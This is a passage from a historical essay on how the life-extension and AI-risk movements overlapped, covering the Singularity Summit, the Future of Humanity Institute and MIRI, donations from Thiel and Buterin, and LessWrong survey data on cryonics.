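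The Summit then took place every year until 2012, and Kurzweil appeared at all seven. The conference also reached people who did not want to support the institute. A writer on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors but planned to attend that year's Summit and encouraged others to go.

MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the sessions at each conference, which makes it possible to count how many dealt with longevity. No title from the first three Summits mentions ageing, longevity or immortality. The next three were different:

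| Summit | Sessions listed | Ageing, longevity or immortality in the title | Regeneration or reviving patients in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, New York | 31 | 2 | 0 |
| 2010, San Francisco | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 2011, New York | 24 | 2 | 1 |

At most eight of the 76 sessions were on longevity or closely related medicine. In 2009 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford spoke on breeding for longevity, and de Grey compared the Singularity with the "Methuselarity", his word for the point when medicine starts to postpone ageing faster than people age. In 2010 Goertzel gave a talk called "AI against aging". In 2011 Sonia Arrison presented her book on the coming age of longevity, and the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov described a project called "Immortality 2045".

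Titles are a crude guide, because a speaker on the brain or on the future in general may also have talked about death. Even fewer titles concern the institute's own subject. Only about five from those three years are about friendly or beneficial AI, the course of an intelligence explosion, or very large risks. Most sessions covered neuroscience, computing, forecasting and the economy. The Summit was a general futurist conference in which both groups had a modest place.

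Which speakers shared the stage may have mattered more than how many sessions each cause had. Near the end of the 2009 Summit, Vassar chaired a panel with de Grey, Yudkowsky and Thiel. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, published an audience member's unsympathetic account. De Grey recalled giving up his hope of becoming a great pianist because there were already plenty of them, and later being horrified that nobody was trying to stop ageing. Yudkowsky said that once he saw the problem, it never occurred to him not to save the world.

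Vassar then asked what each of them would work on if not the Singularity. Yudkowsky chose human rationality and Thiel chose competition. De Grey said he would work on existential risks other than ageing, which implies that he counted ageing as one. Ageing doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, because it kills individuals while humanity survives. The remark shows how easily people on that stage could describe life extension and reducing existential risk as one cause, even though they differ over whether to save each living person or the species.

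The Summit also introduced younger people who later worked on one cause or the other. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, spoke at that year's conference, where Goertzel also spoke about ageing. In 2012, a session for young Thiel fellows included Chris Olah, later a leading researcher on how neural networks work, and Laura Deming, who became an investor in treatments for ageing.

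### From the World Transhumanist Association to Oxford

The first academic home for work on AI risk also had a transhumanist founder, Nick Bostrom. He and David Pearce started the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 with two founding documents, the Transhumanist Declaration and a longer list of frequently asked questions. Bostrom recalls that he produced the list with ideas from Pearce, More, Anders Sandberg and others, and that more than fifty people commented on the drafts. The association remained very informal until 2001, when Bostrom met the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker to discuss its future. Hughes became secretary, and the association adopted a constitution and incorporated as a nonprofit. It later had about 4,400 members, according to Edge's *Nick Bostrom*.

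In 2005 Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. James Martin, a writer on computing who had endowed a new school at the university, paid for its first three years, so the institute, unlike the Singularity Institute, didn't depend on transhumanists for its first money. Martin saw the twenty-first century as a "make or break century" with many connected dangers. Sandberg says Martin's role "cannot be overstated".

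On its first website, the institute promised to study how technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition", an aim that would also have suited the World Transhumanist Association. According to Sandberg, three main interests emerged over the first few years: human enhancement and other transformative technologies, catastrophic and existential risks, and how to think about such uncertain subjects.

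At Oxford, research on human enhancement was mostly about cognitive enhancement, such as improving memory or concentration, rather than life extension. This was the Oxford team's share of a large European project on the ethics and social effects of enhancement, which occupied the institute from 2006 to 2008. Enhancement was a natural interest for Bostrom and Sandberg, but it was prominent partly because the European Union would pay for it. A grant for work on preventing superintelligent machines from destroying humanity would have been harder to get. Sandberg writes that the team produced what the grant required while protecting time for the questions they really cared about, and he quotes a complaint from the period that a lack of unrestricted funds forced the institute to chase academic grants.

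The two interests overlapped most directly in whole brain emulation, the researchers' term for the technology behind mind uploading. It might let someone outlive their body and also produce a machine as intelligent as a person. The institute held a workshop on it in May 2007 and published a roadmap the next year, and Sandberg spoke about it at the 2009 Summit. In 2008 the institute also held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky spoke there, and Hughes attended.

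By 2010 the researchers had come to think that enhancement would have little effect in the coming years compared with catastrophic risks and AI. The debate about the ethics of enhancement had also settled into fixed positions. Bostrom had started a book about existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller. The institute gave an early version to attendees at its first AI conference in January 2011. Sandberg attributes the shift away from enhancement to priorities rather than a loss of interest in transhumanism, and he continued to work on enhancement himself.

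### Selling the Summit and changing the name

The Singularity Institute made a sharper break. In November 2009 an intern uncovered an embezzlement, and the institute reported $118,803 in theft for that year. Luke Muehlhauser, who rose from intern to executive director between April and November 2011, later received much of the credit for making the institute more professional. Some of the pressure to change came from outside. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell published a long explanation of why the charity evaluator did not plan to recommend the institute.

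In mid-2012 the institute began negotiating with Singularity University, which had offered to buy the Summit, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Singularity University was a private provider of courses on new technology, based at a NASA research centre in California. Its founders included Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis of the X Prize Foundation (NASA, 2009), and its first faculty and advisers included de Grey and Goertzel, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. The Summit therefore passed to people at least as close to the life-extension movement as its sellers. Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase in a press release on 6 December.

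The sale led to the new name, because Singularity University and the Singularity Institute had agreed to avoid confusion between their brands. On 30 January the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) gave a second reason, based on its market research. Researchers had warned that they might feel awkward working for an organisation with a narrow or "partisan" name, so the institute chose a dull one like those of university departments. It didn't specify why the old name seemed partisan, but "Singularity" was a transhumanist word that a mathematician might well have hesitated to put on a CV.

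At the same time, training in rational thinking moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which left research as the institute's only main activity. After three months of planning with advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012, and held five more in 2013.

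The leaders gave several reasons for the change. In December 2012, the Singularity Institute told supporters that its years of movement-building had been necessary to create a community of support and a pool of potential researchers, and that this work was now far enough along. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records one of the leaders saying that somebody had to start making technical progress because no one else would. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from doing the research.

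None of these reasons concerns life extension, and nobody at the institute renounced it. In practice, though, the institute had separated from the life-extension movement. Goertzel, Vassar and Anissimov had all left by the end of January 2013, the institute no longer ran a conference with talks on longevity, and a workshop on mathematical logic was of no use to a campaigner against ageing. One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale of the Summit because it had been "always off-topic" for the institute. That would have been an odd thing to say in 2005, when the institute looked for its supporters at gatherings of futurists.

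### The Foresight Institute

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, who were then married, founded Foresight in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. The technology seemed to bear on both causes, so Foresight never had to choose between them. According to Bostrom, machines of the kind Drexler imagined could abolish most disease and ageing and make it possible to revive cryonics patients, but they could also quickly produce vast arsenals of weapons.

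The Singularity Institute found one of its first audiences at Foresight's meetings, and Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his plans for a superhuman AI in time for the May 2000 meeting. Peterson spoke at the Summits of 2006 and 2007. In 2023 Foresight and the Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on whole brain emulation in Oxford, sixteen years after the first.

The Foresight Institute's board still includes people from both causes. Among them are Sonia Arrison, whose book on longevity featured at the 2011 Summit, and Brandon Goldman, an investor who focuses on AI safety to reduce existential risk. In 2025 Foresight ran programmes on both longevity biotechnology and AI safety.

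## Who gave money to both causes, and how much?

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, was the most important donor to both causes when the AI-risk community was at its smallest. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also supported research on ageing, and later gave the Singularity Institute's successor, MIRI, more than three times as much as Thiel had. Thiel, Buterin and Martine Rothblatt of Terasem, who gave far less, account for about $7.1 million of MIRI's recorded donations.

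These totals are easy to misread. In 2010, a gift of $250,000 was at least a third of the institute's income, though it looks small beside $7.1 million. Some of the largest sums in the headlines were conditional promises or tokens that nobody had yet sold.

### Thiel's first gifts

In 2004 Thiel was looking for ways to do good with the fortune he had made from selling PayPal. He invited a group of scientists with radical ideas to dinner, as Cha recounts in *Tech Titans' Latest Project* (2015). The group included Aubrey de Grey and Cynthia Kenyon, a molecular biologist who had doubled the lifespan of a roundworm by disabling a single gene.

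Thiel therefore knew the best-known campaigner against ageing before he made his earliest documented gift to either cause, but that gift went to the Singularity Institute. He matched other people's donations to the institute up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. Donors gave enough to claim the full amount, and Thiel joined the board of advisers six days before the deadline, according to Timelines. Yudkowsky had been hoping to attract this sort of wealthy backer since 1999.

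The institute's move from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, ten months before the matching campaign began, probably helped it win Thiel's support. One commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an early draft of the study of the institute's tax filings, suspected that it would never have won that support if it had stayed in Atlanta.

### The $3.5 million pledge for research on ageing

Thiel pledged much more to fight ageing, promising the Methuselah Foundation up to $3.5 million in September 2006. The foundation was then funding work on de Grey's SENS programme. According to Fight Aging!'s *Peter Thiel Gives Us All a $6 Million Challenge*, he would provide $500,000 over three years for pilot research projects, regardless of what others gave. He would also add 50 cents to every dollar that others gave for SENS research by the end of 2009, up to $3 million, so other donors had to give $6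 million for him to owe the full amount.

| Others give | Thiel's match | Thiel's total, including the $500,000 | New money for SENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| $3 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| $6 million | $3 million | $3.5 million | $9.5 million |

Raising $6 million in a little over three years would have been difficult. The foundation's supporters had pledged about $3.5 million in the previous three years, including money for the mouse prize, which Thiel's offer did not cover. Pledges were also slow to turn into cash. Members of the Three Hundred, the foundation's donor club, could pay $1,000 a year. Even if a member gave all of it to SENS, three annual payments would have brought in only $1,500 from Thiel.

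His name may have helped attract other donors. Within days of the announcement, three people joined the Three Hundred and pledged $300,000 between them, including $250,000 from one person, according to Fight Aging!'s *Longevity Meme Newsletter, September 25 2006* (2006). They may have been planning to join anyway, but the foundation's supporters clearly hoped that a respected investor would bring in others like him.

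The amount Thiel eventually paid is much less clear. The newsletter called the whole $3.5 million a donation, though only $500,000 of it was unconditional. David Gobel's later figure of several million dollars for SENS did not separate Thiel's money from other donors'. If other donors gave about $2.25 million, Thiel would have owed SENS roughly $1.63 million, the same amount MIRI has recorded from his foundation. He may well have given more to SENS than to MIRI, but the terms of the pledge don't show whether he did.

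Thiel said he made the pledge because de Grey's approach would speed up progress in biology, "allowing many people alive today to enjoy radically longer and healthier lives". He was thirty-eight at the time, so he stood a good chance of benefiting himself if de Grey was right.

### Looking for money in the same places

In May 2007 the Singularity Institute launched a $400,000 matching campaign to fund long-term research on safe, self-improving AI. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) named Thiel as the campaign's backer. The institute also released a ten-minute video featuring interviews with de Grey and Christine Peterson. De Grey was helping to publicise the institute while his own programme was trying to raise $6 million.

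Supporters of life extension do not seem to have minded. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on the blog Fight Aging!, welcomed the institute's growth and told readers about the campaign. The title fairly describes two small charities that wanted each other to succeed but needed money from many of the same people.

Thiel probably paid only part of the match. The institute thanked its "matching fund donors" in the plural, and its tax filings record $125,000 from him for 2007, according to *SIAI*. Robert Zahra gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Thiel may have paid the rest of his share in another year, or the campaign may have fallen short of its target.

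He also gave help that does not appear in the accounts. That September he hosted a party at his San Francisco home to open the second Singularity Summit, and about a hundred people came, according to *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*.

### Eight causes in one evening

Late in 2010 Thiel presented both causes to the same wealthy audience at "Breakthrough Philanthropy", an event at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. About 200 people came, and eight organisations, including the SENS Foundation and the Singularity Institute, had about five minutes each to describe their work. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* also lists the Foresight Institute, Humanity+, Singularity University, the X Prize Foundation, the Santa Fe Institute and the Seasteading Institute, which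 wanted to build self-governing cities at sea.

Thiel's foundation promised to match whatever the guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 from each guest to each organisation. Xconomy's reporter calculated that if all 200 guests gave the maximum to all eight organisations, the foundation would owe $1.6 million. Each organisation could have received at most about $200,000 of that.

Jason Hope, an Arizona businessman, made the largest known gift connected with the evening. He gave $500,000 to the SENS Foundation, according to Fight Aging!'s *$500,000 for the SENS Foundation from the Breakthrough Philanthropy Meeting*. The blogger suspected that long conversations behind the scenes had done more than the event to win Hope's support. One writer who attended was surprised by how many guests already had ties to at least one of the eight groups, and thought the event's real purpose was probably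 for the groups' supporters to mix.

If so, this is the clearest documented case of a donor deliberately introducing the two causes' supporters to each other, though Thiel also introduced them to economists of floating cities and designers of technology prizes. He told the audience that all eight groups might sound "really weird and really strange" to outsiders. He contrasted "extensive" technologies, which copy something that already works, with "intensive" ones, which make the best things in the world dramatically better. Anything truly new, he said, was likely to seem weird.

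Thiel supported dozens of unusual causes, so his gifts to these two are weaker evidence of a link between their ideas. A donor who supported only two would probably have seen some connection between them. In an interview with Fortune (2014), Thiel said he looked for an issue that "does some good on its own" and also draws attention to wider problems. Over the previous two years, his foundation had given money to nineteen start-ups, including one that grew leather from animal cells. He could have supported SENS and the Singularity Institute simply because both promised a large technological advance that conventional donors ignored.

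### Why Thiel stopped funding MIRI

Thiel's views on death have changed very little. In a 2015 interview with the Washington Post, he argued that people give up too quickly because they think they have run out of time. He said that an 85-year-old could have earned four doctorates since the age of 65. Fight Aging!'s *Peter Thiel on Longevity Research and the Defeat of Aging* (2015) quotes his conclusion that it is "against human nature not to fight death".

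In an interview eight years later, he complained that humanity had not even tried to conquer death, and said that it should either do so or find out why it was impossible. He also confirmed that he had signed up for cryonics, but Fortune (2023) quotes him as calling this "an ideological statement" that he did not necessarily expect to work.

Thiel's opinion of the Singularity Institute changed completely, as he described in a talk at the Oxford Union, a debating society. The blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage. Thiel recalled that around 2003 people thought a machine as clever as a human would be dangerous and they would have to work hard to make it friendly, but they were still broadly hopeful. He remembered the institute as pushing "accelerationist utopian technology" while taking a little care.

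When he got back in touch with many of these people around 2015, he felt they were no longer trying to develop AI as quickly. He said the mood had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite", meaning that people who had once wanted to go beyond human limits now opposed new technology. He felt his suspicion was confirmed in April 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of making AI share human goals, and that people should try to die with slightly more dignity.

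Timelines also lists 2015 as the year Thiel's funding of MIRI ended. The change in mood is the most natural explanation, though he did not give it as his reason in the transcribed passage.

His memory of the institute is only partly right. Its official purpose until 2006 was to create a self-improving AI, so a donor who wanted faster progress had good reason to support it. But the institute was giving talks on AI and existential risk in 2005, before his first documented gift, and the 2007 campaign he backed was for safety research. The institute had feared the wrong kind of superintelligence all along, though by 2015 it had become much more pessimistic and had largely given up the idea of building a superintelligence itself.

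Thiel also complained in Oxford about people who would not try very hard or put up much of a fight, turning Yudkowsky's own words against him. He says something similar about death, and he seems to object to resignation itself, whether to ageing or to extinction. On this reading, the conviction that led him to fund the fight against death also made him lose patience with MIRI. But his Oxford remarks are about attitude and do not address whether Yudkowsky was right about the danger. Someone who fights hard against death could still want to delay a machine that might kill everyone.

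Thiel withdrew gradually. He spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, a meeting for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. According to the LessWrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he also funded Leverage Research, another organisation in these circles, for many years, but has had little to do with the community in the past decade or so.

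### "Someone like Greta or Eliezer"

By 2025 Thiel described the cause he had once funded as a danger to civilisation. On 15 September he gave the first of four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world. Recordings leaked, and the news site SpaceDaily quotes him as saying that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

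The comparison is less personal than it sounds, because Thiel sees climate campaigners and AI-safety researchers as "legionnaires" who do not know whom they are serving (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*). In his view, they spread fear of catastrophe and call for treaties, moratoriums and worldwide regulation, which a future tyrant could use to rule the world. Lichtenberg takes the theology seriously but observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses, such as the data-analysis company Palantir.

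In a dry response quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Yudkowsky said he understood that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's views compatible with conventional Christian belief.

Thiel repeated the lectures in Paris and Rome in early 2026 and gave new ones in Nashville that autumn. In Nashville he said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI", according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026). By then he also disagreed with the heads of some of the largest AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei.

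Thiel's fear of a world government that uses catastrophe as an excuse is a serious argument about AI policy, and many people who don't share his theology also worry about it. For the history of the two movements, though, it matters more that he gave up the AI-risk cause after funding its work for a decade, while keeping his commitment to life extension. Wanting to defeat death did not commit him to the early AI-risk community's conclusions.

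### Vitalik Buterin

Among donors to both causes, Buterin is the closest to a successor to Thiel. In 2014, when he was twenty, he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave young people $100,000 over two years to pursue their ideas without waiting until after university. The fellowship links the two donors, but it does not show that Buterin got his interest in ageing or AI from Thiel.

Buterin gave $2.4 million to the SENS Research Foundation in early 2018. He explained his support for research on ageing quite differently from Thiel, who talked about human nature. In Fight Aging!'s *An Interview with Vitalik Buterin, Patron of SENS Rejuvenation Research*, he pointed out that many people already gave money to fight cancer and other particular diseases, but very few supported work on ageing, which he saw as the root of the most serious diseases. He had read de Grey's book *Ending Aging* and found its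 approach plausible, since researchers could already lengthen the lives of laboratory animals considerably. He also mentioned the cost of treating and caring for people who were already ill. These are arguments for funding a neglected cause with a large potential benefit, and he mentioned neither AI nor his own lifespan.

He later gave the foundation another $350,000 in ether, the currency of Ethereum, according to SENS Research Foundation's *Vitalik's $350,000 Donation*.

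His gifts of May 2021 are much harder to value. The developers of several joke currencies named after dogs had sent him huge numbers of tokens, apparently expecting him never to use them. He sold large amounts for 15,719 ether, worth about $63 million, and then gave more than 16,000 ether to charities. Fight Aging!'s *Vitalik Buterin Donates More than $2 Million to the Methuselah Foundation* reported that the foundation received 1,000 ether and MIRI 1,050.

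At about $4,000 per ether, the rate he got for the tokens, these gifts were worth roughly $4 million each. The headline's figure of more than $2 million is much lower, and one of the blog's readers valued the 1,000 ether at about $3.5 million. Ether was by far the more established currency, but its price was still volatile enough to leave the size of the gift uncertain by a factor of almost two.

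The Methuselah Foundation also received Dogelon Mars, one of the dog tokens. A news report quoted by Fight Aging! gave the amount as 430 billion tokens, worth $215,000. Readers of the blog pointed to a TechCrunch report that valued the ether and tokens together at $336 million. One reader calculated that the tokens were worth about $225 million at that day's price and had been worth more than four times as much a week earlier. Since $215,000 is roughly a thousandth of $225 million, the 430 billion in the first report was probably meant to be 430 trillion.

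Even if the tokens were worth $225 million on paper, nobody could tell that week how much money the Methuselah Foundation would eventually get for them. Analysts calculate such figures by multiplying the number of tokens by the price in the latest trades, which usually involve far fewer tokens. The price of a joke currency also depends heavily on whether its largest holder is likely to sell, and prices fell sharply when people learned that Buterin was giving his tokens away.

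Buterin's documented gifts to the two ageing charities, excluding the dog tokens, total about $5 million to $7 million, depending on how the ether is valued. MIRI has recorded $5,411,216 from him. By these figures, he supported the two causes about equally.

### Other possible shared donors

Martine Rothblatt gave MIRI $25,000, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. As the founder of Terasem, she supported both causes, but her gift to MIRI was less than 2% of Thiel's.

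Most of the other large donors have no comparable record of funding research on ageing. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, gave MIRI $1,631,447, just over $4,000 more than Thiel's foundation. Staff of the Singularity Institute told Karnofsky (2011) that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal of their ideas, and became a donor when he could not find one. This documented route to the cause had nothing to do with ageing. Tallinn later co-founded two institutes for the study of existential risk, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

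The same page describes Jed McCaleb, who gave $773,137, as a developer of digital currencies, and Loren Merritt, who gave $750,000, as a developer of video software. These brief descriptions do not rule out that either man also gave money to fight ageing, and a smaller donor might have supported both causes without anyone writing about it. The Alcor member who studied the institute's tax filings is known only because he published what he found. The count of three is therefore a minimum.

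### How much of the money came from shared donors?

MIRI's list of contributors, updated on 30 April 2026, allows an estimate of the overlap. Thiel's foundation gave $1,627,000, Buterin $5,411,216 and Rothblatt $25,000. Their total of $7,063,216 is about 18% of the roughly $40 million given by all the donors on the list. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation that began supporting MIRI much later than Thiel, gave $15,925,143, more than twice as much as the three combined.

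Open Philanthropy came to AI risk through its work on catastrophic risks. Its account of one of its grants to MIRI places the grant within that programme and names three people whose opinions the account reflects, including Holden Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend the institute in 2012.

The list covers only people who gave at least $5,000 and wanted recognition, fewer than 200 of MIRI's 4,813 contributors. The totals for recent donors also include matching money that their gifts attracted from others. A dollar given in 2006 counts the same as one given in 2026, though the institute could do far more with it when it had only a handful of staff.

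The biggest omissions are three anonymous cryptocurrency investors, who appear only on MIRI's separate page of donors above $500,000. That page gives no amounts, but it lists the named donors in roughly descending order of their totals. The investor at the top, who gave in 2018 and 2021, is listed before Open Philanthropy, so they probably gave more than $15.9 million. About $15.6 million of it came in 2021. Another, who gave in 2026, is listed between Buterin and Tallinn, and the third, who gave in 2017, is just below Thiel's foundation.

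If the order does reflect the amounts, the three anonymous investors added at least $18 million, and the share from Thiel, Buterin and Rothblatt falls to about 12% at most. That is the whole share from donors to both causes only if none of the three investors also supported life extension. This is far from certain, because MIRI describes all three as Ethereum investors, and Buterin, who invented Ethereum, is a prominent supporter of research on ageing. If the largest anonymous donor also gave to both causes, the share would rise to about 40%.

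Three large gifts made up most of the institute's donations in 2007, and almost two-fifths of the money from those gifts came from Thiel, who also funded the fight against ageing. In February 2011, staff told Karnofsky that the institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, or between 36% and 50%. His gift was more than the combined salaries of the four full-time employees, which were about $226,000.

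*SIAI Fundraising* reports the unexpected finding that the institute was "heavily dependent" on Thiel rather than on many small donors. It concludes that the institute could not have provided the services it did without his early support. The institute might still have stayed open, since it had receipts of $631,794 in 2009 and another rich futurist might have stepped in. But it would almost certainly have been smaller during the years when it was starting the Singularity Summit and paying Yudkowsky to write.

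The institute's staff also cited Thiel when Karnofsky remarked that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute. They named Thiel and Tallinn as probably their two biggest supporters. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel and was still not convinced, but he thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind.

The institute was already becoming less dependent on Thiel. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations, slightly more than Thiel had offered five years earlier. Several of the larger donors who followed first heard of the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky began publishing online in February 2010.

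## How common was the wish to defeat death among rationalists?

Most rationalists who answered surveys about cryonics were open to it, but very few had signed up. In seven surveys of readers of LessWrong, the community's main website, more than half of respondents were considering cryonics or wanted to arrange it. The share who had signed up never rose above 4.3%, though even that was thousands of times the rate in the general population.

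### From the mailing lists to the blogs

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had both argued about AI on the Extropians list. In late 2006 they became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. The Future of Humanity Institute sponsored the blog, and Yudkowsky wrote roughly 700 posts for it. In 2009 he started LessWrong, where readers could publish their own posts. His collected posts, known as the Sequences, dealt with probability, evidence, physics, AI and death, and newcomers were expected to know them.

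Readers who had followed the two men from the mailing lists brought an interest in life extension with them. Their number is hard to estimate because the published answers about how people found LessWrong have no category for the older lists. *2011 Survey Results* reports that 302 of 1,090 respondents, or 28%, had been reading since the Overcoming Bias days. *2014 Survey Results* puts that share at 14%, and almost twice as many people had arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Veterans of the transhumanist lists were therefore at most a minority of LessWrong's readers by 2011, and their share was shrinking.

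But they strongly influenced what the others read about. Cryonics became a standard example of an unpopular argument that a careful person ought to take seriously, because most people reject it at once, often for reasons unrelated to whether it would work, such as its creepiness. In December 2008, after he and Yudkowsky had spent weeks disagreeing in public about how fast an AI could improve itself, Hanson wrote a post announcing that they agreed about getting frozen.

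The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that 252 of 1,766 people in 2016 named LessWrong's support for cryonics as one of their main frustrations with the site.

### The expected-value case for cryonics

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued that a small chance of a very long life could be worth more than cryonics costs, not that cryonics would probably work. In March 2009, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gave the example of someone who earns $50,000 a year and values a year of life at twice that.

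If this person discounts the years after revival by 2% a year, a very long second life is worth $100,000 ÷ 0.02, or $5 million. Hanson halved the figure because people might only half identify with whoever woke up. He then multiplied it by a 5% chance of revival:

$5,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 = $125,000

That was about the price of the most expensive arrangement at the time. Yudkowsky put more weight on how little a young person had to pay each year, which he estimated at about $300 for life insurance and membership combined.

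The answer depends heavily on the 5%. For revival, the brain's structure has to survive the freezing, the cryonics organisation has to last, civilisation has to last, the technology has to arrive, and somebody has to want to use it. If each of these has an independent 55% chance, the chance of all five is about 5%. If each has a 30% chance, it is about 0.24%, and by the same calculation cryonics is worth only about $6,000. Both sets of odds look reasonable to someone with no strong opinion, and there is hardly any evidence to choose between them.

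The calculation also leaves out what else the $125,000 could do. A person who only wants to live longer can ignore that, but someone who hopes to do as much good as possible has to compare this use of the money with giving it to any charity in the world. Hanson's figure for the value of one person's second life doesn't help with that comparison unless the donor has a similar estimate for the alternatives.

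### What the surveys found

The blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, ran the first LessWrong survey in 2009, and he and others repeated it in most later years. The figures below come from *Survey Results* (2009), the write-ups for 2011 to 2014, *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* and *2022 Survey Results*.

| Survey | Respondents | Signed up for cryonics | Considering it | Would like to, but had not |
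|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 1.8% | 59.6% | no such option |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 4.3% | 53.5% | no such option |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 3.7% | 39.9% | 25.1% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 4.0% | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 4.3% | 36.7% | 26.5% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 2.9% | 33.7% | 31.0% |
| 2022 | 186 | 2.9% | 32.0% | 32.6% |

The share considering cryonics fell mostly because the answer options changed. From 2012 people could also answer that they wanted to sign up but hadn't got round to it or couldn't do so where they lived, and in 2016 that they couldn't afford it. The last two columns add up to a nearly constant 62% to 65% from 2012 onwards. The percentages for 2016 and 2022 count only people who answered the question. The 48 people in the 2016 survey who had signed up were 2.9% of those who answered the question and 1.6% of everyone who took the survey.

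Respondents chose whether to take part, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for rationalists in general. About half the people who answered in 2012 had never written anything on the site, while Alexander knew people whose lives revolved around the community but who had not taken part. In 2011, 89% of respondents were men, and the average age was 27. That year, men put the chance that someone then alive would reach the age of 1,000 at 24.7% on average, and women put it at 9.2%.

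That question was about "anti-agathics", a science-fiction term for drugs that prevent ageing. Respondents also estimated the chance that an average person frozen today would be revived, and chose the disaster they thought most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100.

| Survey | Average chance that cryonics works | Average chance that someone now alive reaches 1,000 | Chose AI as the likeliest disaster |
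|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 22.3% | 29.2% | not reported |
| 2011 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 16.5% (second) |
| 2012 | 18.5% | 25.1% | 13.5% (third) |
| 2013 | 22.8% | 27.6% | 14.2% (third) |
| 2014 | 22.3% | 24.6% | 16.2% (second) |
| 2016 | 21.2% | 25.3% | 17.2% (third) |
| 2022 | 21.5% | 35.5% | not reported |

A minority of enthusiasts raised these averages. The median answer on cryonics was 10% in all of these years except 2012, when it was 8%. The median estimate of the chance that someone would live to 1,000 was also 10% from 2011 to 2016.

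The 2016 question asked people to assume that no catastrophe would destroy civilisation first. The median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a disaster on the scale described above, which implies roughly an 8% chance of revival (10% × 80%). By Hanson's calculation, that makes cryonics worth $200,000, the price Alcor charged for whole-body preservation in 2023. Halving the risk of catastrophe would add $25,000, which gives a cryonicist a purely selfish but fairly small reason to care about extinction.

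### Did the same people worry about AI?

Only about one respondent in six or seven chose AI as the most likely disaster. An engineered pandemic came first every time. Openness to cryonics was far more common, but the comparison understates concern about AI, because people could be open to cryonics without giving up another answer but had to pick a single disaster from a list of about eight. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone in 2120 would also have had to choose something else, because that date fell outside the period the question covered.

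In 2014 respondents rated their agreement with MIRI's mission from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9. Those who thought it more likely that someone alive at the time would live to 1,000 tended to agree with the mission more. The correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between belief in cryonics and agreement with the mission was 0.22. These links are real but weak, because a correlation of 0.29 means that one answer accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

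The write-up of the 2014 results also describes as surprising that belief in catastrophe went with *less* belief in cryonics, anti-agathics and MIRI's mission. That interpretation almost certainly reverses the variable's meaning. The variable averaged 72%, and in other years a similar figure is given as the chance of reaching 2100 *without* a catastrophe. If the 2014 variable measured the same thing, people who expected very long lives were slightly more likely than others to expect disaster, as anyone familiar with the Extropians would have guessed.

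These questions measured what people expected, not what they wanted. A respondent who thought superintelligence was coming might predict both thousand-year lives and a serious risk of extinction without having strong feelings about death. The 2022 answers fit this explanation. Between 2016 and 2022, the median predicted date for the Singularity moved from 2080 to 2043, the average estimated chance of someone reaching 1,000 rose by ten percentage points, and the average estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe fell from 76% to 59%. The estimated odds for cryonics hardly changed. Only 186 people responded in 2022, though, so much of the change could be due to who happened to answer.

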